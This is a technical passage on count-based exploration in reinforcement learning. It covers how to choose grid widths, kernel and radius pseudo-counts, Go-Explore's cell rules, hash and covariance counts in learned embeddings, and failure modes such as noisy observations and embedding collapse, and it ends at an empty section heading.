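A wide cell mixes states that differ, and a narrow one has too few visits. A short calculation finds the width at which the two errors together are smallest. Let the quantity of interest, such as the average reward, change by at most L per metre, and let a single measurement of it have standard deviation σ. In a cell of width h, the mixing error is about L·h. If N visits spread evenly over a space of d variables and total volume V, each cell receives n = N·h^d / V of them, and the random error is about σ/√n. The sum is

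error ≈ L·h + σ · √(V/N) · h^(−d/2).

The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h = [ (dσ / 2L)² · V/N ]^(1/(d+2)).

At this width the random error is 2/d times the mixing error, so the total error is (1 + 2/d)·L·h. Since h falls as N^(−1/(d+2)), the best achievable error falls at that rate too.

For the robot's position alone, d = 2, V = 100 square metres and N = 100,000. With L = σ = 1, the best width is about 0.18 m. Each cell then has about 32 visits and the error is about 0.36, half of it from each source. The error is not very sensitive to the width, since it would be 0.42 with squares of 0.1 m and 0.41 with squares of 0.3 m.

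With d variables, halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as many visits, which is 16 times as many for two variables and 4,096 times as many for ten. The table shows the same calculation for 100,000 visits when every variable runs from 0 to 1 and L = σ = 1.

| Variables | Best width | Visits per cell | Error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 1,357 | 0.04 | 8 times |
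| 2 | 0.056 | 316 | 0.11 | 16 times |
| 4 | 0.18 | 117 | 0.28 | 64 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.60 | 4,096 times |

With ten variables, even the best grid only cuts each range in half. The table also makes high dimensions look better than they are, because opposite corners of a ten-dimensional cell are √10, or about 3.2, times as far apart as opposite sides.

Variables with only a few bands also increase the amount of data needed. If heading and speed both matter, each of their 32 combinations gets only about 3,125 of the robot's steps. The best floor square grows to 0.42 m, holds between five and six visits, and leaves an error of 0.85, even if nothing changes within a heading or speed band. Showing that heading is irrelevant would help more than doubling the data.

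### Splitting cells where the visits are

The calculation assumed that visits spread evenly, but a delivery robot spends most of its time in a few aisles. A single width for the whole floor is therefore too coarse for the aisles and too fine for the corners.

An adaptive partition starts with large cells and splits a cell once it has enough visits for its size. Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu built a learning algorithm on this idea in *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019), where the cells cover states and actions together. The formula above suggests when to split: as soon as the random error σ/√n has dropped to the mixing error L·h, which happens at

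n = (σ / (L·h))².

With L = σ = 1, a square 0.5 m wide splits after 4 visits, one 0.25 m wide after 16, and one 0.125 m wide after 64. In an aisle with 10,000 visits per square metre, splitting stops at a width of about 0.1 m, leaving an error of about 0.2. In a corner with 10 visits per square metre, it stops at about 0.56 m, leaving an error of about 1.1.

The new cells need their own counts. If the log still exists, the program can sort the old visits into the new cells. If it instead gives each of four new squares the parent's count of 64, the counts add up to 256 when there were only 64 visits, and a square that the robot has never entered starts with a count of 64.

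Adaptive splitting saves the most cells when visits lie along narrow paths, because dividing an aisle takes far fewer cells than dividing the whole floor. When visits fill all d dimensions evenly, every cell splits at about the same time, producing an ordinary grid with the same rate of N^(−1/(d+2)). Cells stay largest where data is sparsest, so the strip beside the stairwell still needs its hand-drawn boundary.

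### Counting by distance

When a state is near the corner of a floor square, its nearest neighbours are split among four counters, or 256 in eight dimensions. Counting visits near the state, without dividing the space into cells, avoids this split.

Schenke and Wallscheid (2021), in *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration*, replaced the table of counters with a kernel density estimate. This places a small bump over every visited state and adds the bumps up. For one variable the estimate at x is

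ĉ(x) = (1 / (N·b)) · Σᵢ g((x − xᵢ) / b),

where the xᵢ are the N visited states, g is the shape of the bump and b, the bandwidth, is its width. With d variables, the divisor is N·b^d. The result is a density, and an engineer who wants a number of visits has to multiply it by N and by the size of some neighbourhood, so the count still depends on a choice of scale.

The bandwidth b has the same role as the cell width. Schenke and Wallscheid scaled every variable to run from −1 to 1 and used a bell-shaped bump with b = 0.1, a bandwidth equivalent to 0.5 m on the warehouse floor. They advise matching the bandwidth to how far the agent's learning generalises. That is sensible, because a visit should count towards the states the agent learned about from it.

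They consider the bias from an exploration bonus hardly acceptable for controlling machines, so their method leaves the reward unchanged and uses the estimate to start each training episode in the state where coverage falls furthest short of a user-set target. On two standard control tasks and an electric motor, they report more stable learning and better final control than with random starting states. The method requires choosing the starting state. In a simulator, this can be done directly, but on a real machine another controller must first steer the system to that state.

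A kernel estimate is slow to query because each query involves all N past states. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) moves that work to when a state enters the agent's replay buffer. The program finds all stored states within a radius ρ of the new one, sets the new state's pseudo-count to the number of these neighbours plus one, and adds one to each neighbour's pseudo-count. Reading a count afterwards takes a single lookup.

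Variables in different units, such as metres and metres per second, can share one radius only if they are put on a common scale. Yang and colleagues divide each variable by its interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values) over 1.349, which equals the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. They don't use the standard deviation because a few trips to distant states would inflate it. Once the scales have settled, they freeze them and rebuild all counts, because a change of scale can make earlier counts wrong. In their example, the values 0 and 1 lie outside each other's radius, so each has a count of one. A value of 100 then stretches the scale until 0 and 1 are neighbours. Neither is a neighbour of 100, so both counts wrongly stay at one.

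The agent uses the counts to choose where to go next. From its current state s, it gives each candidate goal g the score

V(s, g) / n(g),

where n(g) is the pseudo-count and V(s, g) estimates how soon the agent can get there, from 1 for the current state down to 0 for a goal it cannot reach. The discount factor of 0.99 fixes the exchange rate. A goal 69 steps away has a V of about 0.5, so it beats staying put only if its count is less than half that of the current state. The agent drops a goal when V falls below its value at the time of choosing, a sign that the goal has moved out of reach or was never as close as it seemed.

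Yang and colleagues set ρ to 0.25 in all their tasks except one with eight variables, where they used 0.5. If visits were spread evenly over the warehouse floor, 0.25 would correspond to a radius of 0.93 m, and the average pseudo-count would be about 2,700. That is much coarser than the 0.18 m squares with 32 visits that suit estimating a reward. The setting can still work well, because an agent that ranks goals only needs to know which places it has visited less than others.

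To test the pseudo-count, they trained the same agent with counts from a grid of 50 intervals per variable, which they call true counts. With most radii, the agent covered the space about as widely and evenly as it did with the grid, although the grid was slightly better in almost all tasks. In tasks with few variables, all radii from 0.1 upwards worked about equally well. Smaller radii failed because nearly every state had a count of one, so the score depended on V alone. In the task with eight variables, results improved with every increase in the radius, and only 0.5 was adequate. Halving the radius divides the volume of the neighbourhood by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight, so counting by distance avoids the edges of a grid but still scales badly with the number of dimensions.

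The grid could not serve as a reference in eight dimensions because almost every state had a cell to itself. Two of the eight variables take only two values, but dividing each of the other six into 50 intervals gives more than 15 billion cells. Yang and colleagues instead had to measure the spread of visits from the distances between neighbouring states.

Across the other 13 tasks, with 20 runs each, the full method's coverage was 0.86, averaged over training and over the middle half of the runs. A value of 1 would mean that the agent had visited every cell from the start. AdaGoal and DISCOVER, two rival methods that judge novelty by the disagreement among several networks, reached 0.79 and 0.74, and random actions reached 0.40. These margins are weak evidence about the effect of the counts alone, because the methods also differed in their scoring rules and in how they dropped goals. Versions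 of the full method with a different scoring rule or goal-switching rule also beat both rivals on average. The comparison with the grid is better evidence that the pseudo-count works.

Yang and colleagues concede that counts of this kind do not work on images, however they are approximated. That is true for counts within a radius around raw images, but an older method counted images by first discarding most of the information in each one.

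### Go-Explore and the value of knowing the game

*Montezuma's Revenge*, for years the standard test of exploration, is an Atari game in which the player climbs through underground rooms, collects keys and opens doors. Getting from one reward to the next can take hundreds of precise actions. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that explores the game by keeping an archive of cells. The program picks a cell, returns to a state in it by restoring a saved copy of the simulator, and takes random actions from there. It adds every new cell it reaches to the archive, together with the sequence of actions that led there. If it reaches an old cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old state with the new one. A second phase then trains a neural network to reproduce the best sequences even when the game adds some randomness.

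The method depends heavily on what counts as a new cell. Ecoffet and colleagues wanted a rule that merges similar states without merging ones that are "meaningfully different", and they tried two. The first uses no knowledge of the game. It turns the screen grey, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels, and reduces the shades to 8. Screens that then look identical share a cell. The second rule defines a cell by the player's position in a grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares, the room, the level, and the rooms where the player found the keys they now hold.

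*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), published in revised form in *Nature* in 2021, repeated the comparison with an improved version of the program. While running, the program now adjusted the size and number of shades of the shrunken image to try to spread a sample of recent screens evenly over roughly a target number of cells. The mean scores of the trained networks were as follows.

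| Game and year | Cells from shrunken images | Cells from chosen features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 | 15 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 40 |
| Pitfall, 2020 | 6,954 | 102,571 | 15 |

For comparison, the best earlier method scored 11,618 on *Montezuma's Revenge* under the same test conditions. An average human player scored 4,753, and the human record was 1.2 million. The version using shrunken images therefore outscored every earlier program, and the version using a handful of chosen features also outscored every human.

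Small hand-written programs read the position, the room and the keys from the pixels of the same screens, so the second rule had no access to the game's internal state. Its advantage came from which details it discarded. When screens are shrunk, an enemy's movement can put the same player position in a new cell, while a small change that matters may be lost. The automatic adjustment could not fix this because it measured only how evenly the screens were spread over the cells, not whether two screens in one cell differed in a way that mattered for the game. The designers knew which differences mattered because they knew that keys open doors.

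The factor of 40 overstates the effect of the cells, because in the 2020 experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge* Ecoffet and colleagues also changed how the program chose a cell to return to. They favoured cells with unexplored neighbours, cells where the player held the most keys, and later levels, and they report that considering neighbours helped greatly. *Pitfall* gives a cleaner comparison because they left out these extra weights, which brought no substantial gain there. With cells based on room and position, and without the weights, the program still scored 15 times as high.

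Good cells are also not enough by themselves. In a third experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves. The cells recorded the position of the gripper in cubes of 0.5 m, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and, for shelves with a door, the positions of the door and its latch. Go-Explore found a way to put the object on each shelf within 20 million frames. Ecoffet and colleagues gave the same cells to an ordinary learning agent with a bonus of 1/√n, and it found no reward in 2 billion frames. Grasping had a low count, so its bonus was high, but in 18 of 20 runs the agent had grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it had touched it. The agent had discovered the grasp but could not reliably repeat it. Go-Explore did not have to repeat the grasp, because it could restore the saved state.

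### How a grid goes wrong

The most damaging mistake is to leave out a variable. A counter for position, heading and speed treats a robot with an empty tray the same as one carrying 40 kg, although the loaded robot takes longer to stop. If the tray was empty on all 31 visits to a cell, the first loaded trip is counted as the 32nd visit, even though the robot has never been there with a load. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a rule that ignored keys would put a player at a locked door in the same cell with or without the key, and the archive would keep only one of the two states. Recording the load as "empty" or "loaded" doubles the number of cells, so designers under pressure to raise the count in each cell will be tempted to leave it out.

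A second failure comes from an edge in the wrong place. Suppose the wheels slip on one step in five above 0.6 m/s and never below. The four equal speed bands have edges at 0.5 and 0.75, so the third band covers both kinds of driving. If speeds are spread evenly within it, its average slip rate is 12 per cent, which is wrong for every speed in the band. The width formula doesn't account for this error, because it assumes gradual change. With narrower cells, fewer straddle a sudden jump, but those that do are as wrong as before. As at the stairwell, the remedy is to put an edge where the behaviour changes, here at 0.6 m/s. In the robot-arm experiment, for example, Ecoffet and colleagues divided the positions of doors and latches into steps of 0.2 m but shifted the steps by 0.195 m, so the first edge is only 5 mm from the starting position and opening a door by a finger's width already leads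 to a new cell.

Values outside the chosen limits cause errors that are easy to miss. If the robot rolls down a ramp at 1.3 m/s and the program caps speeds at 1 m/s, it counts the step in the top band, which makes fast driving look better explored than it is. If the program discards such steps, the most unusual moments in the log go uncounted. A position reading of −0.01 m gives interval number −1, which in Python refers to the last entry of a list, so a robot at the left wall adds to the counter for the right wall. The safest arrangement is a separate overflow cell for each limit, with a warning when its count rises.

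Some variables have no natural limit. In the *LunarLander* task, the agent can fly to any height, so Yang and colleagues had to choose a ceiling of 10 for their coverage figures. If the limits are instead the smallest and largest values in the log, one faulty reading of 1,000 m would put the entire warehouse in a single cell when the range is divided into ten intervals.

Limits that are too generous create cells that no agent can enter. In *CartPole*, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the documentation gives limits of 4.8 for the cart and 24 degrees for the pole, but the episode ends at half of each. If a grid used the documented limits, three quarters of its cells would always be empty. Some combinations of values can also be impossible. An engineer may record the robot's heading as a sine and a cosine, to avoid the break between 359 degrees and 0. In a grid of ten by ten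 intervals, the possible headings form a circle that passes through only 28 of the 100 cells.

A zero in such a cell looks the same as a zero in a place the robot has yet to explore. A rule that stops exploring when every cell has ten visits will never stop, and an agent that heads for the cell with the lowest count will keep trying to reach one that it can't. Whether a cell is reachable can also depend on where the agent is. Yang and colleagues built a task with three sealed rooms, in which the agent starts in the third room in only 5 per cent of episodes. The counts there stay low, so an agent in the first room that is guided by novelty alone keeps choosing goals behind a wall. Across this task and another with a one-way trap, multiplying by V cut the choice of unreachable goals to about an eighth. In the warehouse, the floor plan can serve much the same purpose. The engineer can start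 from a square the robot has visited, mark every square it can drive to without crossing a shelf, and leave the rest out of both the target list and the coverage figure.

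## Counting in learned embeddings

Go-Explore scored far higher with cells built from chosen features than with shrunken images, but someone had to know the game well enough to choose the features. Learned embeddings leave most of that choice to training. A neural network learns a map f that turns each observation x into a shorter vector f(x). For the warehouse camera, f might turn 7,056 pixels into 64 numbers. A counter then tallies visits using these vectors. It must still treat nearby vectors as the same, because 64 real numbers hardly ever repeat exactly either.

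The counter cannot correct a mistake made in the first step. If f gives the strip beside the stairwell and the neighbouring aisle the same vector, every counter will treat them as the same state. If it gives them slightly different vectors, whether they are counted separately depends on how coarse the counter is.

### Training objectives as identity rules

Training adjusts f to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network does at some task. A difference between observations tends to remain in f(x) if it helps with the task and to disappear otherwise. The task therefore determines the identity rule, but only roughly, because the network can also keep details it doesn't need.

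The simplest task is reconstruction. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and tries to rebuild the image from it, so features that fill many pixels matter most. If the loss is the sum of squared pixel errors and the warehouse lights dim all 7,056 pixels by 10 grey levels, leaving this change out of the vector adds 7,056 × 10² = 705,600 to the loss. If the painted line at the edge of the strip covers 30 pixels and differs from the floor by 100 grey levels, leaving it out adds only 30 × 100² = 300,000. When the vector is too short to record both, training therefore favours the lighting over the line.

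In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained an embedding f(x) with action prediction, the inverse-model task, which preserves information about what the agent controls. One network computes f(x) for two successive observations, and a second network uses the two vectors to assign a probability to each action. Pathak and colleagues divide the sources of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it, such as another driver's car, and things it can't control that don't affect it, such as leaves moving in the wind. They think good features should cover the first two kinds and leave out the third.

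*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) warns that features learned by predicting actions may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, like the forklift in the aisle.

Training an embedding to predict the agent's action doesn't even guarantee that its features include the agent's position. Suppose the robot moves along a row of numbered squares and can go forward one square, go back one or stay. An embedding that holds only the remainder when the square's number is divided by 3 can predict the action perfectly, because going forward raises the remainder by one, going back lowers it by one and staying leaves it unchanged, with 0 following 2. Squares 0, 3 and 6 then share a vector, even if square 0 is the strip. The contrastive training that Allen and colleagues combined with an inverse model works against this merge, since the merge would make squares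 0 and 4 look consecutive when they never are.

Networks often learn position anyway. *Supervise Thyself* (2019) compared learned features with the true positions of objects in the video games *Flappy Bird* and *Sonic*, and reports that features learned by predicting actions captured the agent's position very well. This suggests that such features would capture the robot's own position, but it is little evidence that they would capture the forklift's.

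Other training tasks approximate criteria that an engineer might have chosen directly. Savinov and colleagues (2018) trained a network to judge whether two observations lie within a few steps of each other, a task that keeps information about reachability and discards appearance. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an embedding with a bisimulation loss. The loss pushes the distance between two vectors towards the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the predicted next vectors. The embedding therefore keeps information about reward and dynamics but, like bisimulation, reflects the fall only if a safety cost is included.

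An agent that estimates values from a fixed set of features already has an embedding. Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the agent should count in those features, because states should be similar only if they share the features that determine their value. This works well for exploration, and the agent doesn't need to train a second embedding. But for a safety count, it has the same weakness as bisimulation.

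Tang and colleagues found out by accident how much the choice matters. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, they built a key by hand from the room, the player's position and a few objects, and their agent scored 5,661. When they added the enemies' positions in the first two rooms, the score fell to 1,672, because the agent could keep finding new states by watching an enemy move. When they used random numbers in place of those positions, the score fell less, to 3,112. The player still has to dodge enemies to survive, so a policy may need information that is better left out of an exploration count. A count of how often the agent has passed an enemy safely would need that information too.

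### Hash counting

The classic way to count vectors is the hash method that Tang and colleagues published in 2016. It draws k random directions, each a list of numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, and records for each direction whether the vector points along it or against it. In symbols, the code is

φ(s) = sign(A · g(s)),

where g(s) is the vector for state s and the k rows of the matrix A are the random directions. The result is a string of k bits. A table keeps one counter per string, and the agent receives a bonus of β/√n for a string with count n.

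Two vectors get different bits for a direction only if the plane at right angles to it passes between them. If the angle between the vectors is θ degrees, the probability of this is θ/180, so they share all k bits with probability

(1 − θ/180)^k.

The probability that two vectors 10 degrees apart share a code is 0.40 with 16 bits, 0.026 with 64 bits and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ with 256 bits. Adding bits therefore has the same effect as narrowing the cells of a grid. Two vectors have an even chance of sharing a code when they are 7.6 degrees apart with 16 bits, 1.9 degrees with 64 and half a degree with 256.

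The code depends only on a vector's direction, so vectors that differ only in length always share a code, however many bits it has. If the robot's vector consists of its distance from the stairwell in metres and its speed in metres per second, then (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 1) share a code, even though the first is a slow robot inside the strip and the second is a fast robot well outside it. Appending a constant 1 to every vector fixes this, because the angle between these two becomes 47 degrees.

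Pixels are a poor input for the hash, so Tang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with a middle layer of 256 units. Each unit has a value between 0 and 1, which is rounded to a bit. With rounding alone, two images could have values of 0.6 and 0.7 at the same unit, which both round to 1, while the rest of the network uses the difference to rebuild both images perfectly. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to each value during training prevents this, because the network can then reliably distinguish only widely separated values. An extra term in the loss pushes every value towards 0 or 1, so that an unused unit doesn't stay near 0.5, where its bit would flip at random. The program then hashes the 256 bits down to 64.

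They trained agents on six Atari games for 50 million steps each and reported these average scores.

| Counter | Freeway | Frostbite | Gravitar | Montezuma's Revenge | Solaris | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 2,869 | 486 | 0 | 2,758 | 121 |
| Hash of pixels | 31.6 | 4,683 | 468 | 0 | 2,897 | 263 |
| Hash of hand-designed image features | 28.4 | 3,150 | 604 | 238 | 1,201 | 616 |
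| Hash of autoencoder bits | 33.5 | 5,214 | 482 | 75 | 4,467 | 445 |

The learned code did best in three games and the hand-designed features did best in the other three, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. With only three to five runs per entry, small differences mean little. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because Go-Explore later did far better on *Montezuma's Revenge*, even with downscaled images.

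When Tang and colleagues hashed pixels for *Frostbite*, increasing the code length from 256 to 512 bits cut the score from 4,683 to 1,117, well below the score without a counter. The longer code captured trivial details, so every screen seemed new. On *Venture*, 512 bits gave the best result, so no single length suits every task.

To save time, they replaced the dictionary with a counting Bloom filter, which stores counts in several fixed-size arrays. Each code adds one to a single position in every array, and the filter reports the smallest of its counters. Other codes may share those positions, so the reported count can be too high but never too low. With six arrays of about a million positions each, their formula gives a probability below one in a million that the filter treats a new code as already seen after 100,000 different codes, but 96 per cent after five million. An exploration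 bonus can still work with such errors, but a safety threshold needs an exact dictionary or much larger arrays.

### Counting neighbours within an episode

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined an embedding trained on action prediction with a count over nearby vectors. Their agent stores the vector for every observation in the current episode. For a new observation, it finds the k nearest stored vectors and adds up their weights, each given by

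K = ε / (d²/m² + ε),

where d is the distance to the stored vector, m² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and ε is 0.001. The bonus is roughly one divided by the square root of the sum.

Because ε is small, only stored vectors very close to the current one add much to the count. An exact repeat adds 1, but a vector at distance m adds only about 0.001. To add 0.5, a vector must lie within a distance of about 0.03m. Ten neighbours at distance m add up to a count of about 0.01, so the observation receives about ten times the bonus of an exact repeat of a single earlier observation. Dividing by m² adapts the scale to each task, but the same physical distance can have a different weight later in training.

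No weight exceeds 1, so the count cannot exceed k. The count can show whether the agent has been somewhere recently, but it cannot reach a safety threshold of 100 visits unless k is at least 100.

The agent also empties the memory at the start of each episode. A state that it has visited thousands of times in earlier episodes therefore earns the same count-based bonus as a new one, provided that both are equally unfamiliar within the current episode. Badia and colleagues designed it this way so that the agent would keep returning to places that lead to unexplored ones. A separate factor between 1 and 5 raises the bonus for observations that are unusual over the whole of training. This factor is based on random network distillation, a prediction-error method. The complete agent reached a mean score of 8,400 on *Pitfall*, which Badia and colleagues describe as the first non-zero score without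 demonstrations or hand-crafted features. That result tests the whole agent, including its way of learning several policies at once, so it is little evidence of how accurate the count is.

### Counts from a covariance matrix

Distances between vectors treat all directions alike. Another kind of count instead measures how much data there is in each direction. Write φ for the vector f(x), and build the matrix

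Λ = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over all past visits, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that makes Λ invertible. The unfamiliarity of a new vector is

u(φ) = φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ.

The quantity u depends only on a state's visit count when each state has its own coordinate, so that its vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each visit then adds 1 to one entry on the diagonal of Λ. After n visits to a state, its entry is λ + n, so u = 1/(n + λ). Solving for n gives 1/u − λ, which serves as an effective count for any vector, and β√u replaces the bonus β/√N.

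With other vectors, visits to one state count partly towards others. Suppose the robot has visited the vector (1, 0) ten times and λ = 1. Then Λ has 11 and 1 on its diagonal. For a query at (0.9, 0.436), which also has length 1,

u = 0.9²/11 + 0.436²/1 = 0.074 + 0.190 = 0.264,

so the effective count is about 2.8. Nearly three quarters of the unfamiliarity comes from the second direction, where there is no data. More visits to (1, 0) can only shrink the first term, so the count for this query will never exceed 4.3, even after a million of them. A count based on distance or angle could keep growing for as long as the robot kept visiting its neighbour.

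This count also gives a bound on the variance of an estimate. If the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of the features and each measurement has variance σ², the random error of a standard regression estimate at φ has variance at most σ²u, which corresponds to σ²/n for a table.

The covariance count can also limit how often an agent meets unfamiliar vectors when the number of states is infinite. Each visit multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + u. The determinant starts at λ^d for vectors with d coordinates, and if no vector is longer than 1, it cannot exceed (λ + T/d)^d after T steps. The number of steps on which u is at least v is therefore at most

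d · ln(1 + T/(λd)) / ln(1 + v).

For 64 coordinates, 100,000 steps, λ = 1 and v = 0.1, this comes to about 4,900. So at most 5 per cent of the steps can have an effective count of 9 or less, whatever the robot does. The number of coordinates plays the same role here as the number of states in Strehl and Littman's proof.

All of this depends on the weighted sum being a good model. Suppose one feature is 1 in the strip and 0 elsewhere, and another is 1 when the robot moves fast and 0 when it moves slowly. The log holds 1,000 slow visits to the strip, with vector (1, 0), and 1,000 fast visits to the aisle, with vector (0, 1). The robot has never driven fast in the strip, but the query (1, 1) still gets u = 2/1,001 and an effective count of about 500. This is correct if the model holds, because the risk of driving fast in the strip is then the sum of the two known risks. At the edge of a stairwell,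 the risks don't add this way, so the count is wrong.

Martin and colleagues avoid the matrix by counting features one at a time. The simplest version of their count multiplies the frequencies of the individual feature values together, then by the number of steps. This takes little computation and generalises from very little data. In their example, the agent has seen (0, 1, 0) three times. The unseen vector (1, 1, 0), which differs in one feature, gets an estimated probability of about 0.1, while (1, 0, 1), which differs in all three, gets 0.002. But the count for driving fast in the strip is just as inaccurate as before. Each feature is 1 on half of the 2,000 steps, so the count is 2,000 × ½ × ½ = 500.

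In the covariance version, the engineer can fix this by adding a third feature that is 1 only when the robot is in the strip and moving fast. The query then points in a direction without any data, and its effective count drops to about zero. A learned embedding might not contain such a feature. Henaff and colleagues used the covariance matrix to compute an exploration bonus within each episode, with features learned by predicting actions. In that setting, a false count of 500 would at worst leave something unexplored. If a safety threshold relied on the same count, the robot would enter the strip at full speed.

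### Quantised codes

A network can also learn the cells themselves. Training a vector-quantised autoencoder produces a list of reference vectors called a codebook. The autoencoder replaces the encoder's output with the nearest vector in the codebook, and that vector's index serves as the key for a counter.

*Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies counting in learned embeddings to offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log and can't try actions to see what happens. The agent can easily overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the log, so the method uses counts to set a penalty instead of a bonus. It subtracts β · ln(t)/√n from the estimated value of a state-action pair, where t is the training step and n is the pair's count.

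The encoder turns each pair into 64 numbers and cuts them into four parts. Each part has its own codebook of 256 vectors, so a key consists of four indices from 1 to 256, one per codebook. This allows 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, keys with only 1,024 stored vectors, and the key's length does not grow with the number of variables.

The main comparison is with GPC-SAC, an offline method that counts in a grid.

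| Measure | Grid (GPC-SAC) | Quantised codes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, 15 simulated locomotion tasks | 78.5 | 83.3 |
| Mean score, 3 mazes and 3 robot-hand tasks | 115.7 | 142.7 |
| Graphics memory | 1.30 GB | 0.20 GB |
| Time per step | 0.46 ms | 0.56 ms |

The codes did better on 13 of the 15 locomotion tasks. Most of the gain in the second row comes from the two larger mazes. The grid scored higher in the smallest maze and one of the hand tasks. Chen and colleagues took the GPC-SAC scores from the GPC-SAC paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. The codes' clearest advantage is that they use less memory.

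Better scores don't show that the counts are accurate. Chen and colleagues tested accuracy only on grid worlds of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 squares, where the states were exact coordinates and the estimated counts matched the true ones. This confirms that their Bloom filter counts correctly when given the right keys, but it doesn't test whether the learned codes group the right states together.

They may not, because the loss measures only how well the network reconstructs the action. The decoder receives the state as a separate input, so the code does not need to record it. Driving forward in the aisle and driving forward in the strip could share a key without raising the loss, although the encoder also receives the state and may give them different keys anyway.

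Quantisation also assigns a vector to the nearest codebook entry even when the vector is far from every entry, so a situation unlike anything in the log can get a large count. In one of the paper's experiments, the autoencoder's loss was almost zero on 100,000 pairs from the log and much higher on randomly generated pairs. A counter could therefore return zero when the loss exceeds a limit and use the key otherwise.

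### Embeddings of a language model's reasoning

A language model already computes a vector for every token, so counting seems to require no separate embedding. Dai, Song and colleagues (*CDE*, 2025) tried to use these vectors to encourage more varied reasoning while training a model on mathematics problems. They took one vector for each combination of prompt and answer, either from one of the last two tokens or as an average over all tokens. They hashed this vector with the method of Tang and colleagues and gave answers with rare codes a larger bonus.

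Most answers landed in the same hash cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished between them. Dai and colleagues conclude that a single fixed vector cannot adequately describe a long chain of reasoning. This is plausible, since two solutions may use the same words and differ in one decisive step. But the hashing could also be part of the problem. If all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, their hashes will share most bits even when the small differences between the vectors are informative. Subtracting the average vector before hashing would be an easy way to test this. Adding bits alone would separate more answers, but perhaps by length or wording instead of method.

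They rejected the covariance matrix for a different reason: inverting it for such long vectors is too expensive. The cost is real, but there is a way to reduce it. For vectors with 4,096 coordinates, a full inversion takes on the order of 7 × 10¹⁰ operations. After a visit to φ, however, a program can update the inverse directly by subtracting

(Λ⁻¹φ)(Λ⁻¹φ)ᵀ / (1 + u(φ)),

which takes a few times 4,096², or tens of millions of operations. With one vector per answer, that is small next to the cost of generating the answer. The harder problem is that training changes the model and therefore all of its vectors, so the matrix soon describes an embedding that no longer exists.

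Dai and colleagues instead built a bonus from disagreement. A critic, the part of the system that predicts the final reward from a partial answer, gets several output heads, each trained on a random share ζ of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions. They prove that, if rewards and transitions are linear in a fixed set of known features, this bonus approaches

√((1 − ζ)/ζ) · σ · √u

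as data accumulates, where u is the unfamiliarity from the covariance matrix. On this account, the heads provide a covariance-based count without any matrix.

With 16 heads, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5 to 48.6, while two heads gave almost no improvement. The average disagreement fell during training and was smaller on training problems than on new ones, as a count-based bonus would be. But the formula gives zero when every head trains on all the data, as in the experiments with four heads. Those scored 48.5, against 48.4 when each head trained on half the data, so the improvement can't depend only on the mechanism in the proof. Heads that start from different random weights will also disagree, which may be enough to help exploration, but is no reason to interpret the disagreement as a visit count.

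### Noise that stays new

An agent with a novelty bonus can earn it indefinitely by standing in front of a television that shows random static. Pathak and colleagues point out that this problem affects visit counts as much as it affects methods based on prediction error. Reconstruction offers only partial protection. A short vector can't store hundreds of independent random pixels, so it will drop most of the static, but what remains can still change a hash code.

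Badia and colleagues built a test for this problem, a 21-by-21 maze in which each wall square takes one of five colours at random at every step. If 200 squares are wall, the same agent position can produce 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, different images. Action prediction is a good solution here because the colours don't help predict which way the agent moved.

An embedding trained to predict the agent's actions works less well when those actions trigger the noise. Suppose the robot can press a button that switches a screen to a random picture. To predict that action, the network has to detect that the picture changed, so f(x) must retain something about the picture. Each press may then produce a new vector and another bonus. An engineer who notices the problem can mask the screen in the image or leave that action out of the bonus.

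### Collapse to one point

A network trained to predict the next vector f(x′) from f(x) and the action can predict perfectly by making every vector zero, but the vectors are then useless. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020) gives this as the reason for predicting actions instead. If the vector is constant, the network can only guess the action from how common each action is, so the loss stays high.

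An embedding trained with a bisimulation loss can collapse in the same way when rewards are rare. Until the first reward or safety cost appears, all reward differences are zero, so a constant embedding achieves zero loss.

Collapse is dangerous because it produces high counts that can be mistaken for thorough exploration. If every image in the warehouse log has the same vector, the hash table contains one code with a count of 100,000, and every part of the floor gets that count. Contrastive training and reconstruction both discourage collapse, since a constant vector fails at either task. The engineer should also record the number of different codes and the variance of each coordinate, and stop relying on the counts if either falls close to its minimum.

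Partial collapse is more common and harder to spot. In the quantised codes, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training used only about 60 per cent of the codebook vectors, because a vector that is never the nearest to a data point is never updated. They instead moved every codebook vector a little towards each data point, with larger steps for closer vectors and rarely used ones. This raised usage to nearly 100 per cent. In their test task, training failed to converge without this change.

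### Counts that outlive their embedding

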